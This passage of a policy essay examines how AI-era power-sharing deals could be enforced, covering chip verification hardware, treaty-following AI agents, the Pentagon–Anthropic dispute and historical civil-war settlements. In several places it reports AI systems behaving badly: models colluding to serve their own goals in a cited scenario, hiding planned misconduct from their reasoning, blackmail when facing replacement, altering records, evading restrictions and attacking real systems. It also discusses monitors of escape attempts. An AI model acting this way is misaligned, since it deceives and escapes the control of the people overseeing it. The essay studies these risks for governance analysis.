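The evidence will often be ambiguous. Officials will have to judge whether missing chips reflect bad bookkeeping or a secret programme, and whether a company's new training method is dangerous. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something they should have stopped.

Kokotajlo accepts that a government might go ahead with a project, betting that its rivals won't use the switch. But using the switch is deliberately meant to bring heavy losses, because a great power that could use it with little loss could threaten to destroy chips over an ordinary trade dispute. Governments would still destroy chips to stop extremely frightening projects, and they would bargain over the rest. Kokotajlo argues that this would be better than the present, when nobody has the inspections or the switch. That comparison is fair, but the heavy losses also mean that the scheme deters a slow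 or disguised breach much less than an open attempt to seize power.

Davidson would instead restrict new data centres and allow more progress in software. If that deal collapsed, the parties would first have to build the chips, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but points out that governments cannot uninvent an algorithm. Davidson's approach would also make hidden projects more dangerous, because better algorithms would get more out of the few chips they had.

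### What verification hardware exists

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why most proposals concentrate on chips. Advanced AI needs a lot of computing power, so controlling the hardware is one way to monitor and restrict how people develop and use AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

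In a typical design, devices called network taps record the data that pass between the chips and the outside world. The owner keeps the records and gives the inspector only a short digital fingerprint of each one, which would no longer match if the owner altered the record. The inspector later picks records at random, and a secure computer repeats the chips' calculations for those records to see whether it gets the same results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how this could protect business secrets and customers' data, because the inspector would see only a report in an agreed format.

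Inspectors can expose violations by checking a small random sample of calculations. If they repeat one in a thousand, an owner who runs 5,000 forbidden calculations has a 99% chance of being exposed. But a matching result shows only that the owner reported the calculation honestly, so the parties also need a way to tell whether the calculation was part of training a new model. Plan A would keep a list of approved programs and models and treat anything else as a violation.

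*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system of this kind that engineers could add to existing data centres using parts already on sale. The system still needs guards and inspectors to make sure the wiring is right. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* adds that the taps have to catch all or almost all communication with the chips, including any signals the owner sends by an unofficial route.

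| Tool | What it could do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and building permits | Find the largest data centres | In use |
| Location checks on chips | Show whether a chip has left an approved country | US policy since July 2025 has been to explore them |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Show what a data centre computed | Parts exist, but the full system is a design |
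| Proof that a chip's memory is empty | Make secret training slower | An early test took about a day per rack and apparently left over 100 terabytes unwiped |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model | Worked in a small test, at over a million times the cost of the original calculation |
| FlexHEG devices | Stop chips from breaking agreed rules | Design |

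Current tools leave gaps. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates the size of the largest sites from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some obscure sites, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Sales records are unreliable where smugglers operate. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports that smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Two governments that both policed the trade would probably do better, but such a wide range is a reason to be cautious about the 98.5% figure.

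Location checks on AI chips could partly solve this problem. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) describes an American AI plan that included such checks but left open how they would work and what they would cost. A chip would typically prove its position with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

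There is a larger gap in verifying weapons. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, because armies will be reluctant to let a rival examine their devices. Verification is therefore most advanced for agreements about developing AI, and least advanced for the shared armies and active shields that would enforce a division of power. Co-rulers may find verification easier than states would, since they already share an army, but whichever of them commands the inspectors would have an advantage.

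### When the AI systems bargain for themselves

Plan A is a scenario in which people transfer control of force to AI systems around 2040, once they are very certain that the systems have the goals their developers intended. Until then, the plan relies on guarded data centres, where AI systems from different companies and countries watch each other and report suspicious acts to people. After the handover, a president or Chinese leader would still make everyday policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

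At that point neither government has a key that can compel the system to use force. Anyone who wanted to capture it would have to do so earlier, while people were still choosing and checking its goals. *Introducing Plan A* expects each country to give its systems its own values, or to let companies and individuals do so, and expects the systems to settle their conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves".

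The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, contains a fictional example of such bargaining. In one ending, the most advanced American and Chinese AI systems negotiate an end to the arms race and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to uphold the treaty. Neither system has the goals its developers intended. They build Consensus-1 to serve their own goals, in proportion to the power each controls, while people believe it is a compromise between the two countries.

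The story is not evidence that this will happen, but the earlier $100 example shows the incentive. Fighting is worth $30 to each side, and honest negotiators would get each side $50. Two dishonest negotiators could keep $38 between them and give their principals $31 each, and both principals would still be better off signing than fighting. Negotiators can take more when their principals would lose more by fighting.

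Joint custody gives no protection here if each government relies on its own AI to inspect Consensus-1, because both AIs helped design it and would approve it. The governments would need auditors that had no part in the negotiations. Weaker models that people understood better might be the safest choice, provided they could still follow what stronger systems had built. Plan A tries to keep that possible by pausing AI development for years at roughly the level of the best human experts. A government can also ask several companies and agencies for competing advice, unless its ruler has replaced his officials with a single AI system.

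## Whether an AI agent would keep a treaty against its owner's orders

A state might make its promises believable by deploying AI agents that refuse to help break them, without giving a rival control over its machines. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that carry out their state's orders except where an order would breach a named treaty. Such an agent would still work for one side, and could run its factories, plan its military operations and spy on its rivals.

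The proposal covers agents that refuse to breach a treaty, not agents that punish the other side's breach. The article discusses policing only as a way for states to supervise the AI agents of private companies and individuals at home. It mentions that its approach might help states honour mutual defence pacts, which could require an agent to act against an aggressor, but it doesn't develop the idea. A treaty-following agent is therefore more like the systems Patell and Guest describe, which would refuse to help their owner overpower a rival, than like Neyman's night watchman.

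Refusal also does little to enforce promises to pay. In the example of a rising A and a declining B, A breaks its promise by paying B 90 instead of 450. A can do this without ordering anything wrongful, simply by not paying the rest. The treaty would have to require A's agents to pay the full amount whether or not anyone in A ordered it. *Treaty-Following AI* allows for treaties that compel action as well as forbid it, and raises the hope that they could make a leading state's promise to share the benefits of AI almost irrevocable.

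If a state could do nothing important without its AI agents, their refusal to break a treaty would strongly restrain it. A ruler who had replaced his soldiers and officials with agents would depend on them much as Myerson's leader depended on his captains. Agents that kept treaties could then restore some of the restraint that automation takes away, unless the ruler could retrain them.

### Why obedient agents weaken a promise

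The proposal adapts law-following AI, an idea from O'Keefe and others for AI agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law. An early argument for it concerns promises that are made before artificial general intelligence exists but must be kept afterwards. States and companies act only through their agents, so such a promise is worth little if the agents who must carry it out are willing to break the law for their principal.

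Suppose two leading AI companies agree to follow common safety rules instead of racing, and to share the profits. One later hands its affairs to an AI agent whose goal is to maximise the company's share value. The agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends it straight to the shareholders. Because the money never passes through the company, the partner would struggle to claim any of it. The agent might also corrupt the legal process if the partner sued. Each company can foresee this before signing, even if it thinks the other's directors are honest, so they probably won't make the deal.

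The companies could instead promise to use only law-following agents and let a neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, check how each side had trained them. They could tell the agents to resolve any ambiguity in favour of tighter limits, and agree not to use an AI lawyer against each other unless both had access to it. A reader objected that people who need inspections have a reason to subvert them. The reader also argued that an inspector could just as well check directly that an AI would not harm the other party, but "harm" is vague, and a written agreement gives the inspector something more definite to test.

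*Treaty-Following AI* applies the argument to states. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press, or worry about sanctions and prosecution. An AI agent that cares only about its state's interests would do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without an order because it judged that its state would benefit, and other governments could not tell whether it had been ordered to. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. If governments automate with agents of this kind, their promises will become less believable, and part of the benefit of treaty-following agents would be to restore that lost credibility.

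### One order from start to finish

In the earlier example, two powers, A and B, have agreed to own equal numbers of AI chips. Suppose A invents a far better computer that doesn't use chips, and an official orders a treaty-following agent to buy 10,000 of these computers. In the simplest design in *Treaty-Following AI*, the agent reasons through the order in writing before it acts.

1. The agent looks for any part of the treaty that the order might breach. It finds the clause on equal numbers of chips. The new computers contain no chips, so the order is not plainly forbidden.
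2. It interprets the clause under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which sets out the usual rules for reading treaties. (The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts these rules as customary law.) The agent must read the clause in good faith, giving words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The ordinary meaning of "chip" favours A. If the preamble states that the parties want to stay equal in computing power, the purpose favours B.
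3. It checks for later agreements between the parties and for how they have applied the treaty in practice. If they once counted some other new processor as a chip, that also favours B. The agent can consult other international rules that bind both states and, if the meaning is still unclear, the records of the negotiations.
4. It estimates how likely the purchase is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows. If the estimate is 60% and the limit is 10%, it refuses. It may suggest something lawful instead, such as offering half of the computers to B.

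Without the preamble and the earlier practice, the estimate might have been only 5%, and the agent would have placed the order. So B's protection depends heavily on how well the drafters explained the treaty's purpose.

The limit on legal risk is also hard to set. If A gives twenty unrelated orders that each carry a 10% risk of breach, there is an 88% chance that at least one breaches the treaty. A limit of 1% would reduce this to 18%, but the agent would then refuse many lawful orders, and A would have more reason to want a different agent.

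If the agent misjudges the order and buys the computers, the state may be responsible under articles that the UN's International Law Commission published in 2001. These cover wrongful acts by a state's own organs and by anyone it instructs or controls, whatever their intentions. Lawyers disagree about whether they also cover AI agents, because the Commission's commentary requires "some action or omission by a human being or group". *Treaty-Following AI* argues that deploying, configuring and instructing the agent may meet this requirement, since people do these things. It recommends treating the agent's conduct as the state's own and not making the agent a legal person, because legal personhood would blur the state's responsibility. The parties could remove the doubt by writing this rule into the treaty.

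B could then take countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations, but these would have little effect on A if the new computers had already made A dominant.

### Loopholes and disputed meanings

An agent that is good at law and loyal to its state may look for ways around the treaty. It could reason that the treaty binds only states, and that an AI agent is neither a state nor an official. The parties can close this loophole by naming the AI models the treaty covers. They would also have to cover every government department, or A could give the order to an agent in an office the treaty doesn't cover.

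Dividing work among several agents creates another loophole. If ten agents each buy 1,000 computers, each may conclude that its own purchase is harmless and that any breach is the fault of the others. An agent would have to consider what the other agents were doing, and its owner could hide that information.

A could also corrupt the evidence that the agents rely on. The Vienna Convention requires them to consider how states have applied the treaty, and anyone can publish false accounts of that. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that was producing as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least a third of the time. The parties could tell their agents to trust only an authenticated record of how each side had applied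 the treaty.

Honest agents may still disagree. Government lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that suits their government rather than the one a neutral judge would choose, and states will probably want the same from their agents. A's agent might see an 8% chance that buying the computers would breach the treaty, and buy them, while B's agent, reading the same text, puts the chance at 60%. Each side could then accuse the other of cheating even though neither had ordered a breach.

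More detailed drafting would help, because agents can work with much longer treaties than officials can. The parties could write separate rules for individual military bases or data centres, and conditional rules for technologies that don't yet exist. But governments may not have the time or the will to negotiate such a text, and a longer treaty could contain more contradictions.

The parties could also let a special tribunal make the final interpretation of the treaty, as many states have done with disputes about the law of the sea, and the agents would follow its rulings. The tribunal could build up a body of decisions before any real dispute arose by judging hypothetical cases, including one about a computer without chips. Humans would still decide what the treaty means, and their interpretation could change over time. But the tribunal could depart from what the parties intended and lead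 them to leave the treaty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body came to play a much larger part in interpretation than its founding treaty formally provided for, and states eventually contested its role. A tribunal that decided how much computing power a great power could own would face much stronger pressure.

### How reliably models follow rules

Models are already fairly good at reading treaties. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, where law students argue an imaginary international case. The judges gave them average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, although the legal analysis was weaker than the organisation and clarity. Models have improved a great deal since then, so reading the treaty will probably not be the main obstacle.

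It is harder to know how a model reached its reading. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but did not use it. Instead, the models gave plausible answers based partly on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations. In other experiments, developers penalised models for planning misconduct in their written reasoning, and the models learned to leave the plans out. A rival therefore can't rely on an agent's written explanations. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could instead test the agents on many cases until both sides accepted the answers, much as people judge a court by its decisions. But this works only if the agents behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

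Evidence is mixed on whether models keep to rules under pressure. In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. The model attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post, and other companies' models often disobeyed explicit instructions. The scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the figure does not show how often it would happen in normal use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but its newer case studies still include agents that altered records, hid a change to computer code, or coached a person to act for them.

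*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, contains more recent numbers.

| Measure | Earlier model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures in one test of reckless behaviour | 25% (Opus 4.5) | 0.8% |
| Destructive behaviour in coding tasks, when testers had written the start of the model's response | 40–48% (Opus 4.6) | 18–25% |
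| Answers in monitored use that got around a restriction | not given | under 0.01% |

Even a rate below 0.01% could allow many violations, because a government might use 10,000 agents that each make 100,000 decisions a year. At 0.01%, they would get around a restriction 100,000 times a year. Most of these cases would probably be trivial, but a treaty partner would have trouble telling the serious ones from deliberate cheating. The coding result is more worrying, because it suggests that a model that usually behaves well is much less reliable once someone has started it on the wrong course, which an owner could do on purpose.

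Real incidents support the same conclusion. Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a different failure. Testers had told several models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and some of them attacked real systems. A government could deliberately tell its agents that they were in a simulation. An agent that would never knowingly breach a treaty might breach one if it believed it was in an exercise.

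Outside monitoring can catch some of these failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. The parties could use a similar filter to stop breaches that the agents miss. But an owner that ran the filter could also switch it off.

These tests and incidents mostly concern models that break a rule on their own initiative. A treaty partner would worry more about an owner who repeatedly orders the agent to break the rule. If an agent refuses a forbidden order 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an owner who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's case studies treat action against a user's instructions as a failure, but a treaty would require it in one narrow area. Developers would have to train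 the agent to disobey its owner there and still obey in everything else.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even if such agents worked, governments might not want them. Anthropic allowed the US military to use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic rejected this language on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts and stopped other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

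The Pentagon had said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it still fought a limit on those uses. This supports Friedman's point that governments value control for its own sake, and may reject a limit even when obeying it would hardly change what they do.

Two courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a parallel designation, calling the record behind the government's actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under a different law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that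 the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

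Thayer (2026), supporting the Pentagon, reasonably argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its AI. A treaty-following agent would add to this uncertainty because it might refuse an order mid-operation based on its own reading of a treaty. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court had accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A government that distrusts an American company with that ability would presumably be even less willing to share it with China.

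But Anthropic's limits bound only the American side, while a treaty would also bind a rival. The November agreement with China on human involvement in military operations suggests that the US government may accept a limit if a rival accepts it too, even though it rejected a similar one from a supplier. A ratified treaty could also change what counts as lawful use. Letting a machine decide whether an order was lawful would be harder for governments to accept, since the November agreement leaves each of them to police itself.

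### Retraining and replacing the agent

The dispute also shows how an owner can get rid of an agent whose limits it dislikes. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. A government that held an agent's weights could instead keep the agent and train away its refusals, which Patell and Guest describe as cheap.

An owner who can retrain its agents to break the treaty is not bound by them. In the example of a rising A and a declining B, A gains 360 by breaking its promise. If retraining its agents costs A 20, it still gains 340. The agents restrain A only if changing them is expensive, slow or visible enough for B to respond in time. If retraining takes a week, monthly inspections would still leave A about three weeks in which its agents obeyed every order. A could also keep a second set of agents, trained without the treaty, in a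 hidden data centre.

*Treaty-Following AI* recognises that the parties would need to verify that their agents remained treaty-following. Inspectors could check that a model's weights still matched an approved version. The agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgements with those of a third party's agent. If B had to inspect every order from A's officials, it would learn many of A's secrets. These methods could make such inspection unnecessary, but they cover only the agents that B knows about.

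A new version of an agent might not follow the treaty, a problem that also affected the guarantees Patell and Guest considered. *Treaty-Following AI* says that most states are unlikely to give agents the access and authority to make sure every successor follows the treaty, and warns that doing so would be dangerous if the agents turned out to have bad goals of their own. The parties could instead lock approved models against any change, but A would then need B's consent to correct its agents' mistakes, which would amount to joint custody. Treaty-following agents therefore cannot replace shared control or inspection, because without either, A's promise would hold only as long as A chose not to retrain its agents.

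A could also withdraw from the treaty openly if the terms allowed it. *Treaty-Following AI* does not settle whether they would. A's agents could follow the treaty perfectly until the notice period ended and then help A take everything.

Co-rulers and company heads cannot make treaties under international law, but their agents could follow a private pact in the same way. If one co-ruler controlled the laboratory that trained the agents, the other would have no more protection than before. If they controlled it together, the agents might stop either of them from turning on the other, but would still carry out their orders against everyone else. Agents that followed the country's laws might refuse some of those orders, at least until the rulers changed the laws.

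## What power-sharing pacts between people have shown

No rivals have yet relied on an AI to enforce a division of power. The nearest evidence comes from pacts between people who agreed to share power in a country, often after fighting over it. These pacts help show whether an outside guarantor makes a bargain hold, and whether the guarantor also preserves the original division of power.

Civil wars are a useful comparison because settling one requires the parties to disarm. Two states that make peace keep their armies and can fight again if the other side cheats, but a government and its rebels have to merge or disband theirs, so each gives up its means of enforcing the agreement just as it takes effect. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this is the main reason such wars seldom end in a settlement, even though the parties often find terms they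 could accept. In 1977, during the war in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather control the army and let his opponents hold every seat in parliament than win a majority and leave them the army.

### How much difference a guarantor makes

Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The parties held formal peace talks in 17 of them. Walter counted a settlement as a success if it lasted five years, and defined a guarantee as an outside power's promise to protect the parties while they carried out the agreement. Guarantees ranged from a public pledge to more than 10,000 soldiers.

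| Wars with peace talks | Settlement succeeded | One side won the war |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| No outside guarantee | 2 | 9 |

The correlation between guarantees and successful settlements was 0.78 in these 17 wars and 0.84 in all 41, where 1 is a perfect match. Ethnic divisions, the presence of a mediator and the ease of dividing the country made little difference. Long and deadly wars were more likely to produce talks, but those talks were no more likely to succeed. The two settlements that lasted without a guarantor, in Colombia and Yemen, were also the only two in which neither side had an organised army of its own to give up.

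Outside powers might choose to guarantee settlements that would have lasted anyway. Walter's best reply is that some parties agreed on everything else but still failed without a guarantee. In 1985 the Ugandan government and its rebels settled how to share the army and the military council, then asked four countries for peacekeepers. Britain and Canada declined, and the parties never carried out the agreement. This makes it less likely that the outside powers' choices explain the whole pattern, but 17 wars are too few to rule out that they explain much of it.

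Walter's definitions also make the guarantors' record look better. About 30,000 mostly Syrian troops enforced the Lebanese settlement of 1976, which counts as a success even though heavy fighting resumed within two years and the war lasted until 1990. Chad counts as a war with no guarantee because the African peacekeepers promised in 1979 did not arrive on schedule, and its coalition government collapsed within months. But parties deciding whether to disarm know only what others have promised them. If Lebanon counts as a failure and Chad as a broken guarantee, the guarantors' record falls from six successes out of six to five out of seven, which is still much better than the two out of ten without a guarantee.

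A worse failure came in Rwanda, after the period Walter studied. The government and the rebels agreed in 1993 to share the cabinet and the army, and the United Nations sent about 2,500 soldiers, enough for a moderate guarantee by Walter's standard. Extremists began the genocide in April 1994 and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on its first full day. Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the force to 270. At least half a million people died.

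In Central America, much weaker guarantees were enough. The 1989 Nicaraguan settlement, one of Walter's cases, had the support of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, who could not have defeated the Nicaraguan army. El Salvador ended its war in 1992 with UN observers and no outside fighting force. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* discusses whether forceful guarantees are necessary at all. These cases suggest that guarantors sometimes help by monitoring the parties, which is the part of an enforcer's job that AI is closest to being able to do.

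The guarantors in Walter's cases were rarely neutral. White Rhodesians, who were badly outnumbered, probably trusted the settlement more because they thought Britain favoured them. Walter also found that demands to disarm made both sides more afraid, and that they felt safer when each kept some weapons the other could see. People could still reject a plan that was 95% safe if they expected to be killed should it fail. A weaker party might reasonably ask for a shared AI enforcer that favours its side, although designers usually aim for strict impartiality.

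### Whether the written terms matter

Most guarantors leave, and the parties then have to rely on what they agreed between themselves. Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002) concludes that the parties need both outside protection while they disarm and guaranteed shares of power in the first postwar government.

In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They compared how long each peace lasted with which kinds of power the agreement shared or divided: political, territorial, military or economic. Peace was more likely to last when the agreement covered more of these four kinds.

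Later researchers disagree about this result. *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (2009) argues that more provisions are not always better, because a government has a motive to abandon those that most harm its interests. Cammett and Malesky (2012) found that only some kinds of power-sharing help, chiefly elections in which voters choose a party and the party decides who takes its seats. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, found that power-sharing rules do not prevent war from recurring. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* finds that sharing works better than its reputation suggests. Governments are most likely to offer a share of power where they fear a rebellion, so a simple comparison with calmer countries makes sharing look worse than it is.

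Researchers disagree partly because they differ on what counts as sharing power. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, notes that one study finds only 9 cases after civil wars since 1945, while another finds 53. Some researchers count rules that nobody follows. One influential dataset lists Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as a leading example of shared government because its 1960 constitution reserves offices for Turkish Cypriots, although the island has been partitioned since 1974. Cyprus had Britain, Greece and Turkey as official guarantors, but in 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup there, and Turkey cited its rights as a guarantor when it invaded.

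Lasting peace seems to depend more on carrying out a pact's terms than on writing them. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) examined 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power, and found that peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties fully implemented those provisions. The cause could partly run the other way, since parties are more willing to merge their armies when the peace is already going well. An AI that carried out the terms automatically would ensure they were fully implemented, but it would not create the goodwill that may have produced some of these successes.

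### How dictators fall

Co-rulers of one state rarely have an outside guarantor, and their pacts have a poor record. Milan Svolik collected data on dictators who held office between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds of those who lost power lost it by unconstitutional means. In the 303 such cases where the cause was clear, regime insiders removed the dictator in 205 and popular uprisings did so in 32.

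A dictator's colleagues have therefore been a much greater danger to him than his subjects. The figures don't show how often promises to share power fail, because they include rulers who never made any and don't count juntas that shared power peacefully for years. But they suggest why co-rulers might want an AI enforcer more than states do. If it reliably stopped coups, it would also end the most common way dictators lose power, although many coups only replace one dictator with another.

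### Lebanon's ratio

Lebanon kept the same division of power for 46 years with no enforcer devoted to preserving it. A 1932 census under French rule recorded a narrow Christian majority. In 1943, as independence approached, Christian and Muslim leaders made an unwritten agreement, the National Pact. The president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim, and by later custom the speaker of parliament was a Shia Muslim. Parliament would have six Christian members for every five Muslims, with Druze counted as Muslims. From 1960 that meant 54 Christian seats and 45 Muslim ones.

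Lebanon's constitution described the sharing of government posts among religious groups as provisional. But as the Christian share of the population fell, Christian leaders had little reason to reopen an agreement that favoured them. Lebanon has not held an official census since 1932, so nobody could prove how far the division of posts had drifted from the population, and these leaders could avoid the question.

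Outside powers then guaranteed two settlements that left the ratio unchanged. In 1958, after a short civil war, 14,000 American troops backed an agreement for a cabinet of two Christians and two Muslims. The 1976 agreement covered only military and security matters, not the political dispute. Walter found more widely that the strongest guarantees tended to go with the least detailed political terms, because parties with detailed terms needed less protection. A strong guarantor may also remove the parties' need to settle their dispute, and an AI enforcer would be stronger than any guarantor Walter studied.

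Syria was a poor guarantor in other ways. It entered the war in 1976 to stop Palestinian and left-wing forces from defeating the Christian militias, but by 1978 it was shelling Christian districts of Beirut. Its army stayed until 2005 and gave Syria great influence over Lebanese politics.

Lebanon's ratio of Christian to Muslim seats in parliament changed only in 1989, when surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in Taif, Saudi Arabia. They gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, which lowered the Christian share only from 54.5% to 50%, and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. The civil war, which ended in 1990, killed perhaps 150,000 people. The ratio was only one of its causes, along with armed Palestinian groups and interference by Israel and Syria.

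The new ratio is out of date too. If Christians are now about a third of the population, as many estimates suggest, they have roughly twice as many seats per head as Muslims. The Taif agreement also called for the gradual abolition of sectarian politics, which has not happened.

An enforcer that stopped the war in 1975 would have saved most of the lives it took, but might have kept the six-to-five ratio in place indefinitely. Most Lebanese would probably have accepted that trade if they had known what was coming. Their grandchildren might disagree, because the leaders who benefited from the ratio would have had even less reason to negotiate.

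### Bosnia's three peoples

The Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, contains the country's constitution. The presidency has three members, a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. The upper house of parliament has five members from each group, and each group can block laws that it says threaten its vital interests. Citizens who belong to none of the three groups cannot hold these offices. Only voters in Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of the country, elect the Serb member of the presidency, and only voters in the other part elect the Bosniak and the Croat.

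Bosnia also has an unusually powerful human enforcer, the High Representative. Governments overseeing the peace choose this official, who can impose laws and dismiss elected politicians (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). In 2004, High Representative Paddy Ashdown removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in one day. NATO initially supported the peace with about 60,000 troops.

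The settlement has prevented another war for more than thirty years. Walter's 1997 study left Bosnia out because its peace had not yet lasted five years. The settlement has also preserved the original division of power, even after the European Court of Human Rights found part of it unlawful in December 2009. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, had complained that they could not stand for the presidency or the upper house. The court accepted that the rules had been needed to end a brutal conflict, but held that this no longer justified excluding everyone outside the groups that shared power.

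Complying requires amending the constitution, and the parties that would have to pass the amendment hold power under the existing rules. The court later ruled for Azra Zornić, who refused to declare an ethnic identity, and for Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak who could not run for the presidency because he lived in Republika Srpska. The discriminatory rules were still in force when the European Union agreed in 2024 to open membership talks with Bosnia.

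High Representatives have revised some of the terms but not others. In 2002 Wolfgang Petritsch, then High Representative, imposed changes to the constitutions of Bosnia's two parts after the country's Constitutional Court ruled that all three peoples must have equal status in both. An enforcer with discretion can therefore extend a bargain's protections as well as uphold them. But no High Representative has opened the presidency to people like Sejdić and Finci. Buchanan's mechanical enforcer could not have made the 2002 changes, because it could never redefine anyone's rights.

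The enforcer's backers have since disagreed over who should hold the office. Christian Schmidt, the High Representative since 2021, announced his resignation in May 2026. Ferstl (2026), in *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?*, mentions reports that American pressure was behind it and says that Petritsch now questions the office itself. In June the United States insisted on an Italian candidate, Antonio Zanardi Landi, but EU countries would not agree, according to Spahic (2026), in *Europe and US clash over name*. Schmidt argued that any successor must keep the power to intervene in legislation, which he said he had used to stop separatist moves in Republika Srpska (Dnevni avaz, 2026, *Šmit otkrio zašto je stvarno napustio BiH*).

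An American diplomat became acting High Representative in Bosnia at the end of June (BSS, *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy*, 2026). In October, Šajinović wrote in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* (2026) that even a permanent successor would have little real power without joint international support. The office still had only an acting head on 2 December (Sarajevo Times, *Crishock after the PIC Session*, 2026).

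The enforcer has the same legal authority as before, but a quarrel among the powers that control it has weakened it, as with a machine in joint custody. The peace also depends on the outside powers' willingness to keep troops in Bosnia, and by the mid-2010s the European force that had replaced NATO's had fewer than 1,000.

### People outside the pact

Outside guarantors did not always preserve the original division of power. Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed the 1972 settlement that gave southern Sudan its own regional government. Ethiopian soldiers overthrew him in 1974. Sudan's president abolished the southern government in 1983, removing a protection the south badly needed, and the country returned to war. In Zimbabwe, the 1979 settlement reserved a fifth of the seats in the lower house for white voters, who were about 3% of the population. British and Commonwealth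 troops left in 1980, and parliament abolished this privilege in 1987. In both countries, the stronger side rewrote the terms once nobody outside would stop it.

Colombia's pact was more like a cartel, which outsiders have reason to fear. In 1958 the Liberal and Conservative parties agreed to divide political posts equally and alternate the presidency, which they did until 1974. The pact ended the war between them but barred other parties from office. Left-wing guerrillas, who had no legal share of power to lose by fighting, founded the FARC in 1964 and fought the state for half a century. Political exclusion was only one of their grievances.

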